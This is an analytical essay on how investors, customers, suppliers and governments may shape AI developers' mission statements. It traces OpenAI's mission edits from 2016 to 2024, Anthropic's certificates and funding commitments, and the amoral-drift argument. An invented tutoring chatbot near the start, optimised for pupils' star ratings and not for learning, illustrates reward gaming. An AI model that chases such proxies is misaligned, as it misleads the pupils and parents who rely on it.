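# How Funding, Markets and Institutions Shape the Stated Goals and Judged Benefits of AI Systems

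## Who pays for AI, and what developers say it is for

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are the companies and research organisations that build systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make those three systems, each say they build AI to benefit humanity. Developers also depend on investors for capital, customers who pay for the product, cloud companies that rent out the computers to run it, and governments that set the terms on which it can be sold. Pressure here means the power of any of these groups to reward or punish a developer for its choices.

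People who argue about whether pressure has changed a developer's purpose often confuse three things. The stated goal is what the developer says its AI is for, whether in a charter, filing, policy or public statement. The operative objective is what training, product metrics and staff incentives actually reward. The judged benefit is the good that an evaluator credits to the system, by some measure.

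### A tutoring chatbot

A developer's stated goal for an AI system can differ from what it trains the system to do and from what it counts as success. In an invented example, a company sells a chatbot that tutors school pupils in mathematics. On its website, the company promises better learning. Pupils rate the chatbot from one to five stars after each session, and the company trains the model on those ratings to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. It then cites subscription growth to its investors as proof that the chatbot works.

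The homework chatbot's stated goal is better learning, but in practice it is optimized for high ratings. A pupil with homework due in an hour may well give five stars for a finished solution and two for a helpful hint. The chatbot's benefit is judged by subscriptions, but the parents who pay for them may have no way of knowing what their child can do without it.

In a made-up example, version A of the chatbot averages 4.6 stars and version B averages 4.1, but pupils who used B score eight points higher on a test taken without help a month later. A company that goes by ratings would release A. Its promise may still be true, since A could be better than no tutor, but the company couldn't tell from what it measures that B was better.

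The gap can be avoided. If pupils rated each session by how much they had understood, their ratings would steer the training towards learning. Someone has to check whether a gap exists, and the company's website is poor evidence. An investor who will put in more money only if subscriptions double can change what the company trains for without any change to the promise on the website. The reverse also happens, when a developer rewrites its mission but trains its product exactly as before.

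### What each party can withhold

Investors can refuse to put money into a developer's next funding round, or agree only on certain terms. For example, as OpenAI entered 2025 planning to change its legal structure, it wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors wanted to back the company but, "at this scale of capital, need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares in a company with a more ordinary structure. Once a developer's shares trade on a stock exchange, investors can also sell them, and a falling price makes it harder to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

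About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, according to the company's S-1, the registration statement that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public (Sebastian Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of those customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Large customers matter most. Anthropic counted about 250 that had each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

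Advertisers pay for attention and can move their budgets to services where people spend more time. A developer that depends on advertising therefore has a reason to keep people using its product, whether or not the extra time benefits them. Google's AI research has long been connected with advertising. Google DeepMind credits Google Brain, one of the two laboratories that merged to form it, with machine-learning systems that rank search results and "serve and organize online ads".

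Suppliers of cloud computing and chips control the hardware that AI developers need. They can raise prices, deliver late or serve a rival first, and some are also investors. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon held a stake in Anthropic worth about $74 billion on paper. Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, and Amazon resells Claude to its business customers. The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined Anthropic's funding round in May 2026, according to GIC (2026), the Singaporean fund that helped lead it.

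Governments can withhold contracts, licences and legal approval. Anthropic could not sell shares to the public until its registration with the US Securities and Exchange Commission took effect. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025 only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Donors can decline to give, or restrict their money to particular purposes. In AI, developers' wealth now also funds donations. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI's business, has initially committed $25 billion to curing diseases and reducing AI's risks. Its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value, so researchers who depend on its grants have some reason to soften their criticism of OpenAI. The same caution applies to Anthropic, which has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit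 fund.

A cautious AI developer can lose customers to its competitors. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, raised the point in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story. She observed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have become more careful about dangerous questions, and asked whether the companies would rethink those limits as they face more competition, including from Chinese open-source models that are likely to answer anything. OpenAI had already raised a similar concern in its Charter, a statement of principles, where it worries about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

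Lawyers have mostly designed protections for a company's mission to guard against pressure from shareholders. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that for private AI companies the bigger threat may come from groups other than shareholders. Amazon's relationship with Anthropic fits that suggestion, because Amazon supplies computers to Anthropic and keeps its control over them whether or not it can vote. Part of Amazon's stake consisted of non-voting shares, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". But Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so it now has public shareholders to satisfy as well.

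### Why the need for capital gives funders leverage

Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, take enormous numbers of specialised chips to build and run. A developer has to reserve this computing power ("compute") years before it knows what customers will pay. Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, in a 10 November 2026 amendment to its S-1, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that sum, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. The company's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo. A full year at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, less than the $70.7 billion due.

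The comparison is less stark because revenue grew by 47% from one quarter to the next and some of the commitments have contractual conditions or termination rights. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) put that part at $213.8 billion, out of a slightly earlier total. Even so, Anthropic must keep growing or keep raising money. It told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said that ordering too little compute could send customers to competitors, while ordering too much could leave the company unable to pay. A developer that owes tens of billions of dollars within the year is less able than one with few bills to turn down an investor's terms and wait for a better offer.

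Developers sometimes cite their mission as the reason for this spending. In its April 2026 principles, quoted by Euronews (2026), OpenAI conceded that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and attributed it to a belief in universal prosperity. If that explanation is sincere, OpenAI's stated goal is one cause of its dependence on outside funding, and that dependence may later alter the goal. Google DeepMind's position differs somewhat because it belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and pressure from outside funders reaches it through Alphabet's business.

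Funders' leverage does not by itself show which way a developer will move. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor, concludes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) that the leading companies resolve any tension "in favor of financial interest". She wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Anthropic's founders have argued that safety and commercial success go together, because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. On their view, a demanding customer may push the company towards its stated goal. The size of the computing bill shows that funders can change a developer's conduct, but settling the disagreement requires evidence about whether they have done so in particular decisions.

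### What "benefit humanity" leaves undecided

The three developers make similar promises under different legal forms. A nonprofit may earn money but may not pay its profits out to owners. OpenAI began as one, and its 2015 certificate, reproduced in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, rules out "the private gain of any person". The directors of an ordinary company run it mainly for the financial benefit of the shareholders, who own it. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people its conduct materially affects.

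| Developer | Stated goal | Legal form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary company |
| OpenAI | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Public benefit corporation |

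These are the current versions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has rephrased its mission over the years. Anthropic's 2021 certificate promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

None of the three specifies which people must gain. If an AI system left nine people $100 better off and a tenth $300 worse off, the group would gain $600 overall. That would meet the goal if "humanity" means the group as a whole, but not if OpenAI's "all of humanity" means each person. In its Charter, OpenAI goes a little further and promises to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", but someone must still decide how much concentration is undue.

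Only Anthropic mentions time, and it does not specify how long "long-term" is. A developer could therefore defend almost any loss today, such as mass redundancies, by pointing to gains that nobody can check for thirty years. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so its mission, read literally, does not cover products that fall short of that standard.

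Google DeepMind and Anthropic address risk with the word "responsibly" or "responsible", but neither word specifies how large a chance of serious harm would make a release irresponsible. OpenAI's one-sentence mission has no equivalent, although its Charter covers safe AI at length and contains some more exact language. The Charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. It gives a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". An outsider could at least argue about whether that condition had been met, though OpenAI leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

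Developers mostly judge for themselves whether their AI benefits society. The experts who spoke to the Associated Press found that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Kreps expected the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". OpenAI's *Our principles* gives an example of the kind of judgement a developer might make. The company can imagine periods when it would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", giving people less power to use AI as they like in exchange for more protection against its dangers. It promises to be open about changes to its principles, but this does not give the people affected a say in them.

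Developers have a fair reason to word their missions broadly. OpenAI argues that nobody can predict how the technology will develop and that a developer must be ready to revise its positions, and a mission written in 2015 and full of numbers would look foolish by now. But broad wording also makes it hard to show that a company has broken its promise. Anthropic, for example, could release a powerful model early because it cures diseases, or hold it back because it is dangerous, and claim in either case to have served humanity's long-term benefit.

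### The order of the work

Finding out whether pressure has changed a developer's purpose therefore takes more than reading its mission statement. The steps are best taken in this order, because each relies on the ones before it.

1. Record the stated goal in its exact words, with the date of every version.
2. Test the causes of any change. A new wording that appears a month after a funding round may have had another cause, and political pressure needs a test of its own.
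3. Check what binds the developer to its goal, including who could go to court or remove a director if the company abandoned it.
4. Check the product: what its makers train it to do, and which uses bring in money.
5. Check the evidence of benefit, beginning with who paid for it.
6. Choose a measure, and say openly which people, what period and what risks it covers. For the tutoring chatbot, that might be a test that pupils sit without it.
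7. Protect the measure. Once the company knows which test counts, it can train the chatbot to drill pupils for that test and nothing else.

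## Recording how a stated goal has changed

Anyone who accuses a developer of abandoning its purpose needs to have read both the earlier and the later statement of that purpose. In early 2026 several writers correctly reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return. But Fortune's article got the word's history wrong, which made the change look like a break with a founding promise.

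Carefully recording how a stated goal has changed means collecting every dated version, ranking the documents by what they bind, comparing the versions line by line, and then classifying each edit.

### Collecting the versions

OpenAI's mission is easier to trace than most because the organisation began as a nonprofit. Most US organisations that claim tax exemption must file a public annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), in which they "briefly describe" their mission. *Openai Inc*, a page in the nonprofit database run by the news organisation ProPublica, covers OpenAI's returns for every year from 2016 to 2024, though ProPublica cautions that amended returns may be missing.

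The goal in the first return had appeared earlier, in OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption, as Beaty (2024) found in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

OpenAI's Form 990 for 2022 has two places for the mission, and both contain only the words "See Schedule O". The mission itself is in that attachment, many pages later, so someone who skimmed the first page would miss that OpenAI added "safely" to it that year.

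Companies can also revise a filing within weeks. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 10 November, so a quotation from "the S-1" needs the date of the version quoted.

### Ranking documents by what they bind

When two documents disagree, the one that binds the developer more tightly counts for more. From most to least binding, they are:

1. The certificate of incorporation, which a company files with a state in order to exist. It sets the company's purpose, and the company has to file an amendment to change it.
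2. A regulatory filing, such as Form 990 or an S-1. An officer signs Form 990 "under penalties of perjury", so a false description is risky, but the organisation can describe a different mission the next year.
3. A published policy, such as OpenAI's Charter. The developer can rewrite it at any time, at some cost to its reputation.
4. A blog post, which usually explains one decision and which nobody expects the company to keep up to date.
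5. An interview, in which an executive may be speaking loosely.

Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, argues that the mission line on Form 990 has "actual legal weight" because the IRS can use it to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. That is a good reason to rank it above the Charter, although it only briefly describes a purpose that the certificate sets. Blog posts and interviews rank low as promises, but they are often the only place where a company explains why it changed its wording.

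### Classifying the edits

Willison loaded OpenAI's nine mission statements into software that programmers use to track changes in code. The software marks every difference between one version and the next, but a person has to decide what each difference means. A useful test is whether the developer could do something that would break one version of the promise but keep the other. If not, the edit is a clarification.

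Suppose the company behind the tutoring chatbot had promised, "We will help every pupil learn mathematics." The edits below are invented.

| Class of edit | Effect on the promise | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | The promise disappears and nothing replaces it | The company removes the sentence |
| Weakening | The promise remains but asks less of the company | "We will try to help every pupil learn mathematics" |
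| Narrowing | It covers fewer people, activities or outcomes | "We will help every subscriber learn mathematics" |
| Broadening | It covers more of them | "We will help every pupil learn mathematics and science" |
| Clarification | The same conduct keeps or breaks it | "We will help every pupil learn maths" |

Narrowing a goal sometimes makes the promise stricter. If the company promised to help pupils learn mathematics "without copying answers", fewer outcomes would count as success. An edit can also belong to two classes, in which case it is better to record both.

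### OpenAI's mission statements from 2016 to 2024

In its first return, OpenAI said its goal was to "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity", and added several sentences on how it would do so. Siviq, a website that republishes IRS data, has the full text. The table shows what OpenAI changed after that, by the tax year each return covers.

| Tax year | What OpenAI changed | Class of edit |
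| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Nothing | None |
| 2018 | Dropped the sentence on community and on openly sharing plans | Deletion |
| 2019 | Nothing | None |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" after "benefit humanity" | Weakening (slight) |
| 2020 | Replaced "We think" with "OpenAI believes" | Clarification |
| 2021 | Replaced "advance digital intelligence" with "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" | Narrowing |
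| 2021 | Replaced "most likely to benefit humanity" with "benefits humanity" | Weakening |
| 2021 | Replaced "help the world build safe AI technology" with "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Narrowing |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" | Narrowing (stricter) |
| 2023 | Nothing | None |
| 2024 | Dropped "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Deletion |
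| 2024 | Dropped "safely" and the passage on safe AI technology | Deletion |
| 2024 | Dropped the aim of spreading benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible, but changed "humanity" to "all of humanity" | Weakening |
| 2024 | Replaced "build" with "ensure", so that the mission also covers systems built by others | Broadening |
| 2024 | Replaced "general-purpose artificial intelligence" with "artificial general intelligence" | Narrowing, on OpenAI's definition of the term |

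Some of these judgments are debatable. The 2021 change from "most likely to benefit" to "benefits" made OpenAI's promise stronger in one way and weaker in another. OpenAI began to promise a result rather than a likelihood, which Willison takes as a sign of growing confidence. But it no longer committed itself to the best available route, so a developer could knowingly choose the second-best route for humanity and still keep the new promise. Dropping "as a whole" in 2020 matters less, because OpenAI still said in the next sentence of that year's return that it wanted AI's benefits to be widely and evenly distributed.

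Even the number of changes needs checking. The Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) lists six different wordings, which make five changes rather than six.

### Openness and financial return

In 2016 OpenAI described itself as "trying to build AI as part of a larger community" and said that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Neither statement remained in its 2018 tax return, which Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces. OpenAI's Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described as new on 10 April of that year, helps to explain the change. In the Charter, OpenAI said it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing, but promised to keep sharing research on safety, policy and standards. It also promised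 to cooperate with other institutions and to seek a "global community". OpenAI therefore reduced its promise of openness publicly and kept the idea of community in a document that is less binding than the tax return.

The phrase about financial return lasted much longer. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in it by 2024. Throughout that time, the nonprofit kept telling the IRS that its mission was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The phrase still appeared in the filing for 2023, which OpenAI signed in November 2024. A stated goal can therefore stay the same for years while the organisation around it changes. Someone who followed only the mission statement would have seen no change to this promise until the filing for 2024.

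The Charter has no equivalent phrase. Its closest statements are that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and a promise to minimise conflicts of interest. Both allow investors to expect a return.

### How long "safely" had been there

Only the mission statements in OpenAI's IRS filings for 2022 and 2023 contain the word "safely", as the list in Gioino's article shows. She was therefore wrong to write that OpenAI had removed a word "found in every IRS filing previously". Intellispect's *Openai Inc* republishes the 2021 text, which has "benefits humanity" without "safely".

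OpenAI referred to safe AI in every mission statement before 2024. From 2016 to 2020 its stated goal was to help the world build "safe AI technology", and from 2021 to 2023 it was to develop and deploy such technology itself. Gioino's claim would have been correct if she had made it about safety in general.

"Safe AI technology" appeared in a supporting sentence and described what OpenAI wanted to exist. "Safely benefits humanity" appeared in the mission sentence itself and made safety a condition on the benefit. An AI system that cured several diseases and also helped someone build a weapon might benefit humanity on balance, but it would be hard to argue that it did so safely. OpenAI's language on safety was therefore strongest in 2022 and 2023, just before it disappeared. The loss of the passage on safe AI technology, which OpenAI had kept in some form for eight years, is arguably a bigger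 change than the loss of "safely", which lasted two years but has received most of the attention.

OpenAI omitted safety only from the mission line of its 2024 return. In the section on the year's accomplishments, it still wrote of "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity" and described a Safety and Security Committee it had formed in May 2024.

### A new priority, or an old sentence?

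Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, noticed the change while reading the 2024 return. In his view, OpenAI is making its profits "a higher priority than the safety of its products". He points out that OpenAI dropped the promises on safety and on financial return together, around the time of a restructuring meant to attract more private investment. He also cites a report by Platformer, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. Ebrahim acknowledges that OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses its mission on its website.

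He does not discuss the Charter, which is the best evidence for a different reading. The whole mission statement in the 2024 return is "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." Apart from a missing apostrophe, this is the mission sentence from the 2018 Charter without its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). On this reading, OpenAI brought its tax return into line with a mission it had published six years earlier, in a document that also commits it to "doing the research required to make AGI safe". The 2020 return offers some support. Its mission line kept the old wording about digital intelligence, but under accomplishments OpenAI described its mission as developing AGI "that benefits humanity". OpenAI had therefore used both versions for years. Its explanation, which Gioino quotes, is that the words changed "to serve the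 same goal".

The Charter shows where the sentence came from, which rules out the simplest version of the accusation, that OpenAI wrote a new mission without safety in it during its restructuring. But the Charter does not explain the timing. After publishing it, OpenAI filed six returns, for 2018 to 2023, and used a mission statement other than the Charter's in all of them. In 2022 it even added a word about safety to that other statement. If OpenAI wanted consistency, it could have copied the Charter's sentence in any of those years.

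When OpenAI copied the sentence from its Charter into its 2024 mission line, it also left out the next sentence, about building "safe and beneficial AGI", and the section on long-term safety that follows. Those commitments still exist, but they are now in a published policy, which ranks one step below a regulatory filing.

The change in wording is not enough to support Ebrahim's claim about priorities. A company can spend more or less on safety whatever its mission says, so testing the claim would take evidence about spending and product releases. He makes a stronger, narrower argument that it will be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. That would be true even if OpenAI had only wanted to tidy the wording. It is less of a worry if other documents bind the boards, and Ebrahim himself lists several safety conditions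 in OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general.

### Anthropic's certificates

Anthropic is not a nonprofit, so it does not have to describe its mission to the IRS every year. Its stated purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, which has more authority than an IRS filing but is harder to find. According to Willison, Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the documents from the State of Delaware and shared them online. The blog post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* shows that Delaware supplies past versions as well as the current one.

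Willison found that Anthropic changed its stated purpose once between 2021 and 2024, replacing humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" with "the long term benefit of humanity". The new wording is broader, because a purely economic gain, for instance, now counts without any argument over whether it is cultural, social or technological. But it also excludes short-lived benefits. The word "responsibly" stayed throughout.

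The counts of one change in Anthropic's documents and five in OpenAI's don't reliably show which company's goal has been more constant, because OpenAI reworded a brief description on an annual form, while Anthropic amended the text that governs the company. A fair comparison would use both companies' certificates, including the one Anthropic has had since it listed its shares in November 2026.

### Three common errors

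People often mistake a summary for the governing text. The mission line on Form 990 is a summary. OpenAI dropped the sentence on openness from that line in its 2018 return, but answered "No" in the same return when asked whether it had made material changes to its governing documents. It had changed how it described itself without, by its own account, changing its legal purpose. News reports also summarize. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic pledges to pursue humanity's long-term benefit "through the responsible development of advanced AI". The certificate says "develop and maintain", as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance quotes it, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* keeps both ideas in its paraphrase. A researcher who compared the news report with the 2021 certificate would wrongly record that Anthropic had deleted "maintain".

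Another error is to date a change to when somebody noticed it. Willison and Gioino both wrote about the missing "safely" in February 2026, four months after OpenAI completed its restructuring. But OpenAI signed the return with the old wording on 13 November 2024 and the return with the new wording on 17 November 2025. The wording changed between those dates, either before or after the restructuring. The tax year can also mislead. OpenAI signed its 2018 return on 15 November 2019, so a timeline that dates the loss of the openness sentence to 2018 places it before the creation of the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, although the edit may have come afterwards. Anyone testing what caused an edit should record the earliest and latest dates on which it could have happened.

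The third error is to assume that an organisation has dropped a commitment because one passage no longer mentions it. In its 2022 return, under accomplishments, OpenAI wrote that its related organisations were legally bound to follow "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", "unencumbered by profit incentives". A year later it wrote only that they were bound to pursue the mission. The mission line of the same 2023 return still has "safely" and "unconstrained", so the omission does not by itself show a retreat on safety or profit.

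In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI. The new principles it published in April 2026 omit this promise, and Demystify declared the clause "gone" in *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026). However, the Charter is still on OpenAI's website with the clause in it. The omission is a good reason to ask OpenAI whether it still considers itself committed. Until it answers, the accurate entry is "in the Charter, absent from the 2026 principles".

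## Testing whether money caused the change

OpenAI changed the wording of its mission sometime between November 2024 and November 2025, and that same year it was negotiating with investors and changing its legal structure. The overlap proves little, because leading AI developers raise money so often that almost anything they change will follow an investment. To show that money caused a change, an investigator needs evidence that the developer would have acted differently without the money.

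### Five tests

Each of these tests can produce a result that counts against influence as well as one that supports it.

| Test | Supports influence | Counts against influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | The developer made the change while it was seeking the money or soon after | The developer had settled on the change before it needed the money |
| Funder's stated conditions | A contract or public statement ties the money to the change | The funder paid without the change, or never asked for it |
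| Internal documents | Staff discussed the money when they made the decision | Staff gave each other different reasons in private |
| Comparison | Similar developers that did not need the money kept their goals | They made the same change |
| Rival explanations | The developer already knew the facts it now cites when it made the original promise | It learned something new that would justify the change even if no money were at stake |

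Suppose the company behind the tutoring chatbot replaced its promise of "better learning" with "faster homework" a month after an investor put in $20 million. The timing is consistent with the investment having influenced the change. The case for influence would be strong if the investor's contract required subscriptions to double, or if managers told each other that the investor disliked the old promise. It would be weak if a tutoring charity with no investors had made the same change, or if the managers had drafted the new wording a year earlier because a trial found that pupils learned nothing.

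Timing is the weakest test of whether money caused a change in goals, because a developer may change its goal before any investor asks, to attract money it expects to need. A stated condition of funding that requires the change is much better evidence, though an investor sometimes asks for what the developer already wanted to do.

The investigator also has to count the developers that came under financial pressure and kept their goals. Suppose a journalist finds ten developers that weakened their goals, eight of which had taken a large investment in the previous year. Suppose also that 40 developers took such investments and ten did not. Then eight of the 40 with investment weakened their goals, and so did two of the ten without it. The rate is 20% in both groups, which the journalist could not have learned from her ten cases alone.

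Cases where funding failed to change a developer's mission are harder to find, since an unchanged mission is rarely news. The most informative are those in which a funder asked for a change, the developer refused, and the funder took its money elsewhere.

### How owners who value a mission can still sell it

Investors can cause a company to lose its social purpose even when most of them value that purpose. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this amoral drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains their argument.

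1. A buyer sees that the company would earn more without its social purpose and offers shareholders more than the current price for their shares.
2. Each shareholder weighs the extra money against the harm to the public, but counts the harm only as far as she feels responsible for it.
3. In a company with many owners, one person's decision hardly ever settles the outcome. She feels little responsibility, and she sells.
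4. Directors who want to keep control see this coming. They drop the purpose themselves, so that no buyer can promise higher profits by dropping it.
5. Directors also tend to believe that they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value, so they may drop the purpose even when no buyer has appeared.

In this example with invented numbers, a woman owns 1,000 of a company's 1 million shares. A buyer who will drop the company's mission offers $10 a share above the market price, and dropping it will cost the public $50 million. She counts a tenth of that, $5 million, as if it were her own cost. She has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether the sale goes through.

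- Her gain from selling is 1,000 × $10 = $10,000.
- Her expected moral cost is $5 million × 1/1,000 = $5,000.

She sells. If the other owners reason in the same way, they gain $10 million between them and the public loses $50 million.

Now suppose that the shareholders vote on the offer and the result binds everyone. If the sale goes through, she receives the extra $10,000 however she voted. Her vote changes both the money and the harm only if it decides the result, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Because the same chance applies to both, she can compare $10,000 directly with $5 million, and she votes no. She would vote no if she counted anything more than a five-thousandth of the public cost.

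A vote protects the mission less well when one owner has a large stake. In this example, someone with 600,000 shares would vote for the sale, because he would gain $6 million from it and values the harm at $5 million.

The model assumes that a company has many small shareholders who can sell freely, and that a buyer can take control by buying their shares. It also assumes that the mission reduces profits and that anyone who refuses the offer loses the extra payment. Hart and Zingales discuss remedies that follow from these assumptions. A founder can write the mission into the charter, issue shares with unequal votes, or appoint a board that shareholders cannot easily replace.

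OpenAI and Anthropic used remedies of this kind while they were private companies without many small shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the remedies failed to guard against "superstakeholders", meaning staff, suppliers and others whose work or resources the company needs and who hold a large stake in its future profits. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Microsoft (both an investor and a supplier) and employees whom OpenAI could not replace got him reinstated within days, without a shareholder vote.

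That episode is good evidence that superstakeholders have power, but weaker evidence of drift towards profit, because employees may have backed Altman out of loyalty or because they thought the board had acted badly. Anthropic's stock market listing has since made it more like the company Hart and Zingales had in mind.

### OpenAI's two changes of structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that depended on donations, including $38 million from Elon Musk, one of its founders. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, controlled by the nonprofit, with ordinary shares that have no cap on returns.

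Musk sued, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, of turning a charity into a business. The trial in *Musk v. Altman* produced three weeks of testimony about OpenAI's motives. In May 2026 the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so the evidence has to be weighed without a court finding on his accusation.

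OpenAI announced its capped-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and Microsoft announced its first investment, of $1 billion, that July. The founders had discussed a for-profit even earlier. Musk testified that he left after his co-founders decided to start one and would not give him a fair share of it. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control and stopped funding OpenAI when they refused. On either account, the founders were arguing over ownership before Microsoft invested. Microsoft therefore did not impose the 2019 structure, which the founders created to attract investors.

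The pressure behind the 2025 change is much easier to document. OpenAI had written that investors needed conventional equity. In March 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to a deal worth up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

However, investors did not need every change OpenAI had planned. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and SoftBank still went ahead with its investment. The money evidently depended on investors receiving ordinary shares, but not on ending the nonprofit's control.

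Musk alleges that OpenAI had to remove its profit caps as a condition of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. But in a letter to staff in May 2025, Altman described the capped-profit structure as OpenAI's current one. Either Musk has the date wrong or the 2023 deal changed the caps without abolishing them.

Private notes written at the time deserve more trust than testimony given years later by people with a fortune at stake. Brockman kept a journal in OpenAI's early days, and Musk's lawyer questioned him about one entry, in which he described creating a for-profit company without Musk as "morally bankrupt". The entry shows that Brockman was thinking about a for-profit and saw a moral problem with how it might treat Musk, but it doesn't show whether he wanted the money for himself or for computers.

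William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, said that only Musk's own testimony supported his story, while Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, called the evidence of a broken charitable trust "quite strong". Musk owns a competitor, xAI, which gives him a reason to want OpenAI's structure undone.

None of OpenAI's closest rivals tried to pay for frontier AI with donations. Google DeepMind has Alphabet's money, and Anthropic could sell shares from the start. The Allen Institute for AI, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, was still a nonprofit when OpenAI restructured, but it had a wealthy patron and did not try to match the largest developers' spending. This suggests that the cost of competing at the frontier caused the change more than any one investor's wishes did.

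**Rival explanations.** OpenAI's founders may have learned that donations could not pay for their plans. Musk's $38 million was less than half of one percent of what Microsoft put in during 2023 alone. Altman's letter explained the 2025 change by saying that profit caps had made sense when it looked as though one developer might dominate, but made less sense once there were many. The number of developers had grown, but his explanation supports the same change investors were asking for, and SoftBank's deadline accounts for the timing better than the gradual arrival of competitors does.

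Money very probably caused OpenAI to change its legal form in 2025, and the need for money was probably the main cause of the 2019 change. The evidence does not show whether money also changed the stated goal. None of the investors' terms described here mentions the mission statement, and the tax return without the word "safely" could have been written before or after the restructuring.

### The case for taking the money

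Developers have a serious argument for accepting investors' terms, and Anthropic's founders have made it most fully. The argument is that other companies will build powerful AI whatever any one developer does, so a careful developer that stays small would have little effect on how the technology turns out. One at the frontier can study the most capable models, show rivals that safeguards are practical and speak to governments with some authority. Staying at the frontier requires chips and staff, which developers pay for with investment and sales. On this view, commercial success is a means to the mission, and turning down capital would leave the frontier to less careful developers.

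Evidence supports some of the argument. Anthropic (2023) wrote that it had consistently found work with frontier models essential for developing new ways to reduce AI's risks. After it published its policy on catastrophic risk that year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that have now adopted such policies, and found that the policies had served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company without a leading model would have found it harder to start the spread of these policies.

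Each company that joins the race gives the others a reason to hurry, so a developer contributes to its rivals' speed. This weakens the premise about other developers. A developer's influence can also spread weaker standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's later changes as an excuse to lower their own commitments.

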